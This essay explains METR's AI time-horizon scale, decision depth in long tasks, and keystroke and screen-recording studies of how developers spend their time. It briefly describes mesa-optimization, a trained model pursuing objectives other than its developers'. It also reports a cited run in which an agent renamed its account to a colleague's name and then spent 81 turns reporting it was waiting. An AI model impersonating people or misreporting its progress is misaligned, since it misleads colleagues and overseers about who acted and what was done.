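# What fills the hours when skilled people complete software and research tasks

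## What does it mean to say that a task takes a skilled person four hours?

Researchers who test AI systems often describe the difficulty of a software or research task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains the best-known scale of this kind, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its examples, a professional takes about three seconds to pick the shell script out of a list of four file names, and nine minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only example files as a guide to the conversion rules, takes 56 minutes. Reworking a tool for testing trades on a graphics processor, with the goal of making it thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

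If a defined task takes a skilled person four hours, that means four hours of work, excluding breaks and meetings. This figure is the task's human completion time. METR uses human completion times to measure what agents can do. Agents are language models that work on a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success equals a stated level, usually 50%. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

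Length in this sense also differs from the total amount of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up and finish within the hour. It wants the work within each multi-hour task to be connected. Its typical case is debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

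### How METR times people

METR gets most of its durations by paying people to do the tasks. These baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, with software engineers having somewhat more than the others. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog review with the same title as the paper, says that baseliners can earn extra pay for speed or success, and that they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours.

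The first paper drew its tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering tasks in machine learning. SWAA (software atomic actions) supplied 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR timed more than 800 attempts, which totaled 2,529 hours.

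Only successful attempts count toward a task's duration, and Kwa and colleagues class 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks as successful. That leaves an average of between three and four usable times for each task that anyone timed in those two collections. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, defended the choice in a January 2026 note for METR, arguing that baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so their hours were poor evidence of its length. But some presumably failed because they needed more time, and leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are.

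METR then combines the successful times by taking their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If one baseliner finishes a task in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4, so METR would list it as a four-hour task although nobody spent four hours on it. The ordinary average would be five hours, or 25% more. Kwa estimates that using ordinary averages would typically raise METR's durations by about that much. The geometric mean can be defended when times vary by multiples, because one very slow person raises it less than the ordinary average. Still, a four-hour rating summarizes the work of several people, who may have spent their time quite differently.

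The rating also depends on who does the task. Top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, and so would people who already know the project. METR thinks its durations probably overestimate how long a professional needs in their day-to-day job, and advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. On a small set of changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. "A skilled person" here means someone skilled in the field but new to the task.

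### From human hours to a time horizon

Once the tasks have ratings, METR runs each agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The formula of Kwa and colleagues is

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the predicted probability that a given agent completes a given task, t is the task's human completion time, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon in the same unit. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. METR takes t from the human data and looks for the h and β that best fit the agent's record.

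As an example, an agent might have a horizon of four hours, with β set to 1 and natural logarithms to keep the arithmetic simple. On a four-hour task the two logarithms cancel and p is 0.5, as the definition of h requires. On a one-hour task the difference is log 4, about 1.39, and p is 0.8. On a 16-hour task the difference is −1.39 and p is 0.2. Because p depends only on the ratio of h to t, going from one hour to four lowers the agent's chances as much as going from four to 16. This β is fairly realistic, because it makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter.

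Tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI agent, so the 50% success rate at the horizon is an average. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves much of the difficulty for an agent unexplained. The relation between human time and difficulty is also not quite the straight line in log t that the formula contains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a flexible curve and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI.

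### The horizons of 2026

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa took this uncertainty seriously and admitted to having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

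METR had too few hard tasks to measure the longest horizons reliably. A horizon is easy to locate when an agent fails a good number of tasks above it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger task suite in January 2026, acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks in that suite. On May 8, 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite.

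METR has since extended the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length the best models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures apply to work with a checkable result. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

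Faisal also mentions that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, a limitation METR acknowledges. "A work week" here is usually someone's judgment of how long the work would take, rather than a record of people doing it.

### How firm the durations are

The first paper also used estimates, but fewer of them. Of its 169 tasks, 148 had human times and the other 21, all from HCAST, had only a researcher's guess. Those 21 were probably not a random selection. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks lack baselines. The eight-hour limit that the blog review describes would partly explain this, because if METR applied it throughout, no baseliner could have finished a 30-hour task.

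RE-Bench is a special case because its eight hours are a time budget. METR set all seven tasks at a fixed length of eight hours and let the quality of the result vary. The pass mark for agents was the average score that people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. Someone who had the decisive idea in the second hour and someone who was still making small improvements in the eighth would both count towards the same eight-hour standard, so the figure shows when METR compared results rather than how long the problem needed.

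How much a person gets done in a fixed time also depends on their tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark, notes that the RE-Bench baseliners were free to use language models, which should have made them faster than people working alone. In a more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, so how long the task takes a person depends on which model they use.

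Correcting for the weak spots can raise or lower the estimated horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that random error in the human times tends to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. By one approach, correcting for this would cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, included failed attempts that had been left out, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of the human times all being too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another. That would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon could become anything between 1.7 and 9.2 hours.

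The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every one of ErnestScribbler's variations. This fits Kwa's defense of the method, which is that METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even a sizeable error in the lengths of the long ones has little effect on the estimated pace of progress. Cunningham's point still leaves some doubt about how much that pace picked up in 2025. I would not expect this robustness to extend to the question of what the hours consist of.

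 A task with an estimated duration has no recorded hours to take apart, and that describes most of the long ones.

### Task time and the working day

Human completion time includes only the time spent on the task itself. It leaves out the meetings, email, questions from colleagues and other work that also fill a developer's day. Someone who can spend half of each eight-hour day on a task needs one day to finish a four-hour task and two days to finish an eight-hour one. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues define a one-month task as 167 working hours, while a calendar month has about 730 hours.

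The distinction matters for reading time-use studies, which record what people do at work and for how long. Many of these studies report activities as shares of the whole day. If developers spent a quarter of the day writing code and half of it on meetings and email, writing code would make up half of the remaining time, which is the time that goes into tasks. This second share is the relevant one for a four-hour task. Waiting can count as task time or as something else. If a developer sits through a ten-minute test run because the next step depends on the result, those minutes belong to the task. If the developer answers email in the meantime, a time-use study would record the same ten minutes as communication.

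### Why the contents of the hours matter

What fills the hours of a long task matters to a debate in AI safety about mesa-optimization. Training is an optimization process that adjusts a model until it scores well. In mesa-optimization, the trained model also optimizes, searching internally through possible plans or actions for the ones that do best by some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Some arguments that AI systems will learn to search this way start from the length of their training tasks. According to these arguments, long tasks are full of choices whose results appear only much later, so a system that works out consequences before acting should score higher than one that responds to whatever is in front of it, and training should favor the internal search. This assumes that thinking ahead helps on long tasks. The outcome of four hours of human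 work may depend on an early design choice that causes trouble three hours later, but the hours may also go into reading unfamiliar code, running it and dealing with the next error message. METR insists on tasks that hang together, but that doesn't show whether they require thinking ahead. It makes later steps depend on earlier ones, and a person can often cope with that by remembering what has happened so far, without predicting what comes next.

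## How does the depth of a task's decisions differ from its length?

Two tasks that METR would each rate at four hours can differ widely in how much thinking ahead they need. Describing this difference requires distinguishing five quantities.

Human completion time is the working time that METR's ratings express. The step count is the number of actions someone takes to complete the task, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test. The dependency chain is the longest series of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Decision depth is how many later steps someone must think through to choose the next one well, at the points where the choice matters. Deliberate planning is the time a person spends comparing possible courses of action before taking one. It can differ from decision depth, which is a property of the problem, because people can spend a long time on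 an easy choice or make a hard one without noticing that it was hard.

A few limits connect these quantities. A dependency chain can't contain more steps than the task does, and deliberation can't take longer than the task. Looking past the end of a task is pointless, so the step count also caps the decision depth. Within those limits the quantities can come apart in every pairing:

| Large | Small | Example |
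|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Step count | Starting a three-hour build, waiting for it and reading the result |
| Human completion time | Dependency chain | Labeling 2,000 log entries that have nothing to do with one another |
| Decision depth | Human completion time | Spotting within a minute a chess sacrifice that pays off five moves later |
| Human completion time | Deliberation | Following a long installation guide line by line |
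| Step count | Dependency chain | Correcting spelling mistakes in 200 separate files |
| Step count | Decision depth | Stepping through a program in a debugger until a value goes wrong |
| Step count | Deliberation | Retyping a printed table of 500 figures |
| Dependency chain | Decision depth | Upgrading a database through twelve versions, one after another |
| Deliberation | Dependency chain | Taking an hour to choose between two similar libraries, then installing one |
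| Decision depth | Deliberation | Recognizing at a glance a design that pays off ten steps later |

People who work on the time-horizon scale know that a task's duration differs from its number of steps. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein said one intuition behind task length is the number of actions a task requires, but he thought this was very hard to pin down. One of METR's longest tasks is to find two inputs that give the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Rein said this task depends more on expertise than on serial actions. The number of steps also depends on who does the work. According to METR, AI agents finish tasks faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking fewer things up.

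*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum essay, makes the broader objection that the time a task takes is generally a poor guide to its difficulty. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. The same problem arises when comparing software tasks with one another, as METR mostly does.

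### Two tasks of four hours each

Suppose an online shop's nightly invoice job has stopped working, and a developer new to the code takes four hours to repair it. The job fails with an error about a missing file. The developer finds the file under a new name and corrects the path. Then the job fails on a date in the wrong format, then on a customer without an address, and so on for sixty steps of about four minutes each. The developer can always use the last error message to guess what to try next. A wrong guess wastes four minutes and is easy to undo. The developer thinks for about 20 seconds before each step, or about 20 minutes in total.

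Another developer spends four hours building a booking database for a clinic, in twelve steps of about 20 minutes each. The first step is to decide whether to overwrite a booking when it changes or keep every earlier version. Overwriting makes each of the next five steps a little easier: creating the tables, writing the code for new bookings, for changes and for cancellations, and importing the old records. Step seven is a report showing what the schedule looked like on any past date, which the clinic asked for at the start. A developer who chose overwriting no longer has that information, so they have to redo steps two to six and lose about 100 minutes.

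| | Invoice bug | Booking database |
|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Step count | 60 | 12 |
| Dependency chain | about 55 | about 10 |
| Decision depth | 0 | 6 at the first choice, about 0 afterwards |
| Deliberation | 20 minutes | 10 minutes, nearly all at the start |

The invoice bug takes five times as many steps as the database task and twice as much deliberation, but only the database task requires looking ahead. Its depth comes from a single choice, so an average over its twelve steps would barely show it.

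Mistakes can raise a task's length rating. Suppose one baseliner chooses well at the start and takes 240 minutes, while another fails to look ahead, has to redo the work, and takes 340. METR would list the task at their geometric mean, about 286 minutes, although the first choice was equally deep for both.

Bug hunts can also require deep decisions. A program may have two wrong settings, either of which is enough to crash it. Correcting one then has no visible effect, so a developer who judges each change by its immediate result will probably undo it. To keep the first correction, they have to consider what it could achieve together with a second.

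### What METR's rule excludes

METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another. It treats a search for a few details in ten million words of text the same way, since many people, or many parallel calls to an AI model, could share the work. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the time horizon measures "serial human labor."

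In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure depth separately from length. They draw a plan as a graph of tool calls, in which an arrow from one call to another means that the later call needs the earlier one's result. The plan's depth, d, is the number of calls in the longest chain, and its breadth is the total number of calls divided by d. In their example, an agent is asked whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. It looks up Google, looks up Instagram, finds Instagram's parent and compares the two companies. The Google lookup can run alongside the other lookups, so the four calls have a depth of 3 and a breadth of 4/3. A thousand separate problems, each counted as one call, would have a depth of 1 and a breadth of 1,000.

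METR's rule excludes tasks that someone could trivially split into independent pieces. It still allows tasks with a little parallel work, as well as long chains of easy steps. METR's typical multi-hour task, debugging a complex system, can look just like the invoice job.

An extreme case is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had separate language-model agents vote on each move, and completed all the moves without a mistake. Fairly small models without special reasoning training were enough. Each move starts from the position the last one left, so the chain runs to over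 a million steps. But a simple rule determines every move: the player moves the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between makes the only legal move that leaves it alone. A player who knows this rule doesn't need to look ahead. Without it, the first move is hard, because the right peg for the smallest disk depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even, and the reason becomes clear only much later in the game.

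A long task can be difficult even if it involves no decisions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the models received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers supplied the whole plan, so the models had nothing to decide. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without intermediate reasoning, was almost always right on the first word, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Even if accuracy stays constant at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to half after 69 steps. An agent's failure on a long task is therefore weak evidence that the task needed foresight.

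### How recent papers define length

Most definitions of a long task for AI agents are based on the number of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. It separates this from how much text a model can attend to at once and from whether a system keeps information between steps, both of which the literature also calls "long". Sinha and colleagues also equate task length with the number of steps.

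The HORIZON benchmark of April 2026 includes a more careful count of actions and a measure that sounds like decision depth. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy needs. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, from the search to the checkout, has an H* of 8, even if a particular agent makes mistakes and takes more actions. H* works less well for tasks that consist mostly of finding something out. If the optimal policy already knows where the faults in the invoice job are, it can skip most of the sixty steps, and H* leaves out the search that filled the developer's afternoon.

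Their other measure, compositional depth s, is the largest number of decision nodes on any path through the task. A purely sequential workflow has s = 1, while a task of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has s = 3. This measures branching, which needn't involve lookahead, because an agent can check whether A holds and follow the matching instruction. In the experiments, s is even less a measure of decision depth, because Wang, Bai and colleagues raise it by inserting extra steps, such as permission checks or database filters, or by combining several independent tasks into one. They plot success against the number of subtasks, and success drops sharply as s grows. The combined tasks are close to what METR's rule excludes, except that the agent must also keep track of several goals at once.

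*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one recorded run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague where some code was. It renamed its account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

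Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They call a task long-horizon if its outcome materially depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. This definition is closer to what makes long work hard, but an agent can do all three by keeping good records and noticing errors. Their distinction also applies to people, because the completion time recorded for a successful baseliner includes dead ends. Four recorded hours may contain one hour of necessary work and three hours of looking in the wrong places.

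### Measures of lookahead

A few researchers directly measure how far ahead an agent has to look. In *Depth or Description?*, Sengupta (2026) studies agents that can ask questions, with a small penalty for each, before predicting something hidden. In one case, the agent must predict whether the number of ones among three hidden bits is odd or even. A correct prediction earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns nothing. Knowing one or two of the bits leaves the odds at 50:50, so a planner that considers at most two questions finds only the penalties and stops. If answers are reliable and the penalty is 0.03 per question, a planner that considers all three finds a gain of 1 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.91. The whole problem takes three questions, and none depends on the answer to another, but a planner has reason to ask the first only if it also considers the other two.

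*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a formal measure related to decision depth for systems that learn by trial and error. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps one must search ahead to find the best next action if random play is used to judge everything after that. In most of the paper's 155 game environments, it was much shorter than the game. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could play optimally by always taking the action with the best average result under random play afterwards.

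How much lookahead a choice requires also depends on what the chooser knows, as the Towers of Hanoi showed. Sengupta gives an example in which an agent must predict whether two hidden bits differ and may ask two questions. The agent can ask about either bit or about something irrelevant that has four possible answers. A simple rule is to ask whatever reveals most about the hidden state. If the agent's description of that state contains only the two bits, an agent following the rule asks about both and predicts correctly. If the description also includes the irrelevant item, asking about it looks most informative, and the agent wastes a question. Exact two-step lookahead succeeds under either description. An experienced database designer may be like the agent with the good description. They routinely ask "Will anyone need past versions?", which leads them to the right first choice without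 having to think through the next six steps. Anyone measuring decision depth therefore has to specify whose knowledge they are assuming, which for METR's tasks would be a skilled newcomer's.

Two studies using WebQSP, a set of questions answered by following links in a database of facts, reached seemingly opposite results about planning. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, choose each link by how promising it looked on its own. At the first step, the model often chose what they call myopic traps, links that score best at the moment but lead to worse results later. Accuracy fell quickly as questions required more links, but more slowly when the model also simulated what would follow. All strategies did equally well when the researchers forced the correct first step, and all failed when they forced a trap. As with the booking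 database, most of the depth was in one early choice. The researchers also prove that such a choice can make the result arbitrarily worse even when a task has only two steps.

Otani and colleagues tested other models on WebQSP and several similar question sets. They found no evidence that accuracy differed between agents that chose one tool call at a time and agents that wrote a complete plan first and revised it if a call failed. This held for short and long dependency chains, and the complete plans used a third to a half as much text. The most likely explanation for the contrast with LLaMA 3.1 8B is that it had to pick links by a local score, while Otani and colleagues' step-by-step agents could use the whole question to choose each call and may have considered later calls without writing them down.

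## Where does a developer's time go when it is recorded minute by minute?

The time someone takes to complete a task doesn't show what they did during it. The most detailed records of how people spend their working hours come from programs that run in the background and log every keystroke, click and mouse movement.

In *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, Minelli, Mocci and Lanza (2015) used a logging program called DFlow to record 18 developers working on their own projects. The developers wrote in the programming language Smalltalk, using Pharo, a code editor with built-in tools for searching, running and debugging programs. DFlow collected about five million events in 738 sessions totaling 197 hours. By the researchers' analysis, the developers spent 70% of this time on understanding code, 14% on arranging windows, 8% outside the editor, 5% on editing code and 4% on navigation (finding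 and opening pieces of code).

Three doctoral students supplied 86% of the recorded hours, and one of them supplied 407 of the 738 sessions. The averages weight developers by their number of sessions, so that student has more than half the weight in each one. Weighting by hours would lower the share of time spent on understanding only slightly, to about 68%. But the second most active participant spent 53% of their time on understanding and 29% on arranging windows, so a different mix of people could have given quite different results.

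### How software turns keystrokes into activities

No event in the log carries the label "understanding". Minelli and colleagues inferred the activities in four steps:

1. They joined events into bursts. Two key presses or mouse events belong to the same burst if less than a second separates them, they happen in the same window, and no new kind of action, such as a search, starts in between.
2. They sorted the bursts by content. Typing in a code window is editing, opening a class or method is navigation, and dragging a window is handling the user interface. Two kinds of burst count as understanding. One is inspecting the data inside a running program. The other is moving the mouse without clicking, because screen recordings showed developers using the pointer to guide their reading.
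3. They assigned the gaps. If more than a second passes between two bursts, the gap counts as understanding, unless the mouse has left the editor. In that case the time until it returns counts as time outside.
4. They removed gaps of more than five minutes, on the assumption that the developer had gone away.

The one-second limit is an estimate of how long people take to start a thought after finishing a movement. Psychologists' estimates range from 0.15 to 1.5 seconds, and Minelli and colleagues report that using other values in this range did not affect their findings.

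Amann, Proksch and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of Visual Studio Usage in Practice*, used a different rule for time without input. They logged professional developers at a company that makes tax and accounting software. The logs were anonymous, so the researchers could only narrow the number of participants to between 27 and 84. Their program, FeedBaG, counts an activity as continuing for up to 15 seconds after the last input. If nothing has happened by then, it records inactivity. The researchers don't claim to know what developers are doing during that time. FeedBaG also ignores mouse movements.

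Suppose a developer is repairing a program that rejects some dates. One minute of the work could look like this:

| Seconds | What the developer does | DFlow's rules | FeedBaG's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Types a condition | Editing | Editing |
| 6–18 | Rereads it without touching anything | Understanding | Editing |
| 18–21 | Clicks through to the method that reads dates | Navigation | Navigation |
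| 21–46 | Considers whether to change that method or convert the date beforehand | Understanding | Navigation until second 36, then inactivity |
| 46–50 | Follows a line of code with the mouse | Understanding | Inactivity |
| 50–56 | Types the conversion | Editing | Editing |
| 56–60 | Drags a window out of the way | User interface | Configuration |

Under DFlow's rules, 41 seconds of the minute (68%) count as understanding, 12 as editing, four as window handling and three as navigation. Under FeedBaG's rules, 24 seconds of the same minute (40%) count as editing, although the developer typed for only 12. Another 18 count as navigation, 14 as inactivity and four as configuration.

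The published results differ in the same direction. Amann and colleagues analyzed 588 working days. Excluding pauses of more than five minutes, developers spent 28.5% of their time in the editor on editing and running code, 22.4% on navigation and 37.6% on short periods of inactivity. They spent 0.9% waiting for builds. The builds ran for about four times as long, but developers usually kept working during them. Pauses take up 66% of the time in the Pharo data, and Amann and colleagues suggested that the workplace, the editor or the programming language might explain the difference in inactivity.

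The 15-second rule probably explains much of it. FeedBaG recorded a short inactivity only after 15 seconds without input, and it counted those seconds as part of some other activity. With 153 short inactivities in the average day, they add up to about 38 minutes. Adding the 77 minutes that FeedBaG recorded as short inactivity brings the share of editor time without input to roughly 56%, even with pauses of between one and 15 seconds left out. Developers in both editors therefore probably spent more than half of their editor time without typing or clicking.

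### What the pauses contain

In the Pharo data, pauses make up 94% of what Minelli and colleagues call understanding. Bursts that show someone examining a program, either by inspecting data or by moving the mouse along the text, take up only 4.3% of the recorded time. The 70% figure therefore depends almost entirely on the decision to count pauses as understanding.

Minelli and colleagues describe a pause as time when developers reflect on the code they have just written and plan their next steps, and they count both as understanding. This makes it hard to tell from their figure for understanding how much of a task consists of decisions, though it matters little to researchers who want to build better tools for reading code. In the example, the developer spends 25 of the 60 seconds choosing between two repairs, and DFlow's rules count all 25 as understanding.

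Pauses can also contain things that require no thought. Under these rules, watching a two-minute test run without moving the mouse counts as understanding code, and so does reading messages on a phone. Minelli and colleagues mention the phone problem, but they expect an opposite error to cancel it out, because developers may consult documentation while they are outside the editor. The two errors can cancel out only if distractions are fairly rare. Time outside the editor is 8% of the total, so even if developers spent all of it on documentation, it could offset distractions in no more than an eighth of the pause time.

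Some indirect evidence suggests that developers spend many pauses trying to understand code. Amann and colleagues found that developers paused more often on days when they navigated more, with a correlation of 0.9. Longer days probably don't explain this, because they would also increase the time spent editing, and the correlation between navigation and editing was only 0.2. Developers may pause because they are unsure of something and then look it up, or they may look something up and then pause to read it. But planning a change could produce the same pattern, because developers also have to visit the places the change would affect.

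In the Pharo data, sessions in which developers left the editor more often also contained more time spent understanding code (a correlation of 0.63). Minelli and colleagues take this as a sign that interruptions force developers to find their way back into the code. But they compared totals for each session, and longer sessions usually have more of both, so session length could explain at least part of the correlation.

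### Beyond the code editor

Time outside the editor is a small part of the Pharo sessions, but it can be a large part of a working day. At the tax software company, the average day lasted eight hours and 32 minutes. Developers actively used Visual Studio for two hours and eight minutes and had other applications in the foreground for nearly three and a half hours. FeedBaG couldn't record what they did in those applications.

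Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, extended the logging to web browsers and document editors. For two weeks they followed 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies, working on seven projects that ranged from 300,000 to 11 million lines of code. The logs covered 3,148 hours at the computer, or about 40 hours per person in ten working days, and excluded meetings and meals.

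The classification largely follows the Pharo study, including its rule that a pause of one second to five minutes counts as comprehension. On average, developers spent 58% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation, 5% on editing and 13% on everything else. Comprehension in web browsers took up 27% of total time, compared with 20% in the code editor and 10% in documents.

The navigation share is about six times the one in the Pharo study, probably in part because Xia and colleagues count more activities as navigation, such as using a search engine or clicking on a scroll bar. Their comprehension category is also broader in one respect, because they have no separate category for window handling and count most clicks outside menus and lists as comprehension. Dragging the window in the example would probably count too, raising comprehension from 41 seconds to 45.

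In the browser, "comprehension" goes well beyond reading about a program. Xia and colleagues sorted a random sample of 3,000 visited pages by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Searching for solutions to a problem | 42.8% |
| Testing or debugging the project's own web pages | 24.3% |
| Project and company management | 14.2% |
| Learning, for example from tutorials | 8.5% |
| Email and forums | 6.5% |
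| Unrelated to work | 3.7% |

The management pages include the system where developers submit their monthly reports. Reading email also counts as comprehension, because a message may describe a bug. These are shares of pages, not time, but they suggest that the 58% includes a fair amount of ordinary office reading.

To check the software, Xia and colleagues filmed the screens of two developers for four hours each and went through the videos with them. The results agreed closely. The software classified 58.26% of the first developer's time as comprehension, and the review put it at 58.31%. But the developers could label their time only as comprehension, navigation, editing or other. There was no category for planning, such as weighing up two designs, so the check can't show how much of the comprehension time was planning.

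The study's analysis of 200 sessions with more than 20 minutes of comprehension gives a better idea of what happens during the pauses. The researchers used screenshots and logs to work out why each session had taken so long. In 92 sessions the code had few or no comments, in 83 the developer had to refine a web search or go through many results, in 79 the documentation was missing or unclear, and in 75 the names in the code were meaningless. A session could have several causes. One developer spent half an hour in a class of more than 2,000 lines while looking for a bug. Another spent over two hours on a requirements document whose rules for transferring funds were too short to be clear.

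These cases seem much closer to reading than to looking ahead. The list of causes came from interviews about why comprehension takes so long, which may have steered it towards obstacles to reading. The researchers were prepared to add causes if a session didn't fit the list, but they never had to. Still, it is easier to tell from a screenshot that code lacks comments than to tell what the developer is thinking about.

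Developers with more experience spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension. The share was 66% for those with less than three years in the profession, 56% for those with three to five years, and 44% for those with more than five. One senior developer said in an interview that after more than 20 projects, most of them similar, a requirements document was enough to picture the code, but expected to need a lot of time for comprehension in an unfamiliar kind of project. If that is typical, the lower share among senior developers depends partly on working in a field they already know. The groups did not work on identical tasks, so some of the difference may also come from the kind of work companies give senior staff.

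Maintaining existing software also seems to involve more comprehension than writing new software. Xia and colleagues report that comprehension took 63.22% of developers' time on maintenance projects and 53.54% on new development. They give the same two numbers for Java and C# projects, although the groups contain different projects, so at least one of the pairs is probably a copying error. The figures for individual projects still support the general pattern, ranging from 56% to 64% for the three maintenance projects and from 52% to 59% for the four development projects.

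### People labeling screen recordings

A person watching a screen recording can often see whether a developer is reading code, waiting for a test or has left the desk. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial for METR in which people labeled recordings this way. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects. The tasks were mostly bugs and new features, and took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

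The trial's main result was that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to prefer recordings to people's impressions of how they spent their time.

METR's labelers went through 143 hours of video and described what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. The researchers then removed recordings with technical faults, forbidden AI use or a length that differed too much from the time the developer had reported. That left 84 hours from 74 tasks, 44 with AI allowed and 30 without. They sorted 27 detailed labels into eight categories:

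- writing code
- testing and debugging
- reading or searching for information
- using Git, which keeps track of code versions, or managing the working environment
- writing prompts for an AI system
- waiting for its output
- reviewing its output
- idling or doing other things

Three of these categories apply only to work with AI, which leaves five for a developer working without it, and none of the five is planning. One of the detailed labels is "thinking", which labelers could use when a developer was at the computer and seemed to be working out what to do next. It seems to fit only the last of the eight categories. Labelers could identify thinking only when it interrupted everything else, because a developer who scrolls through a file while deciding how to change it looks the same as one who is just reading it.

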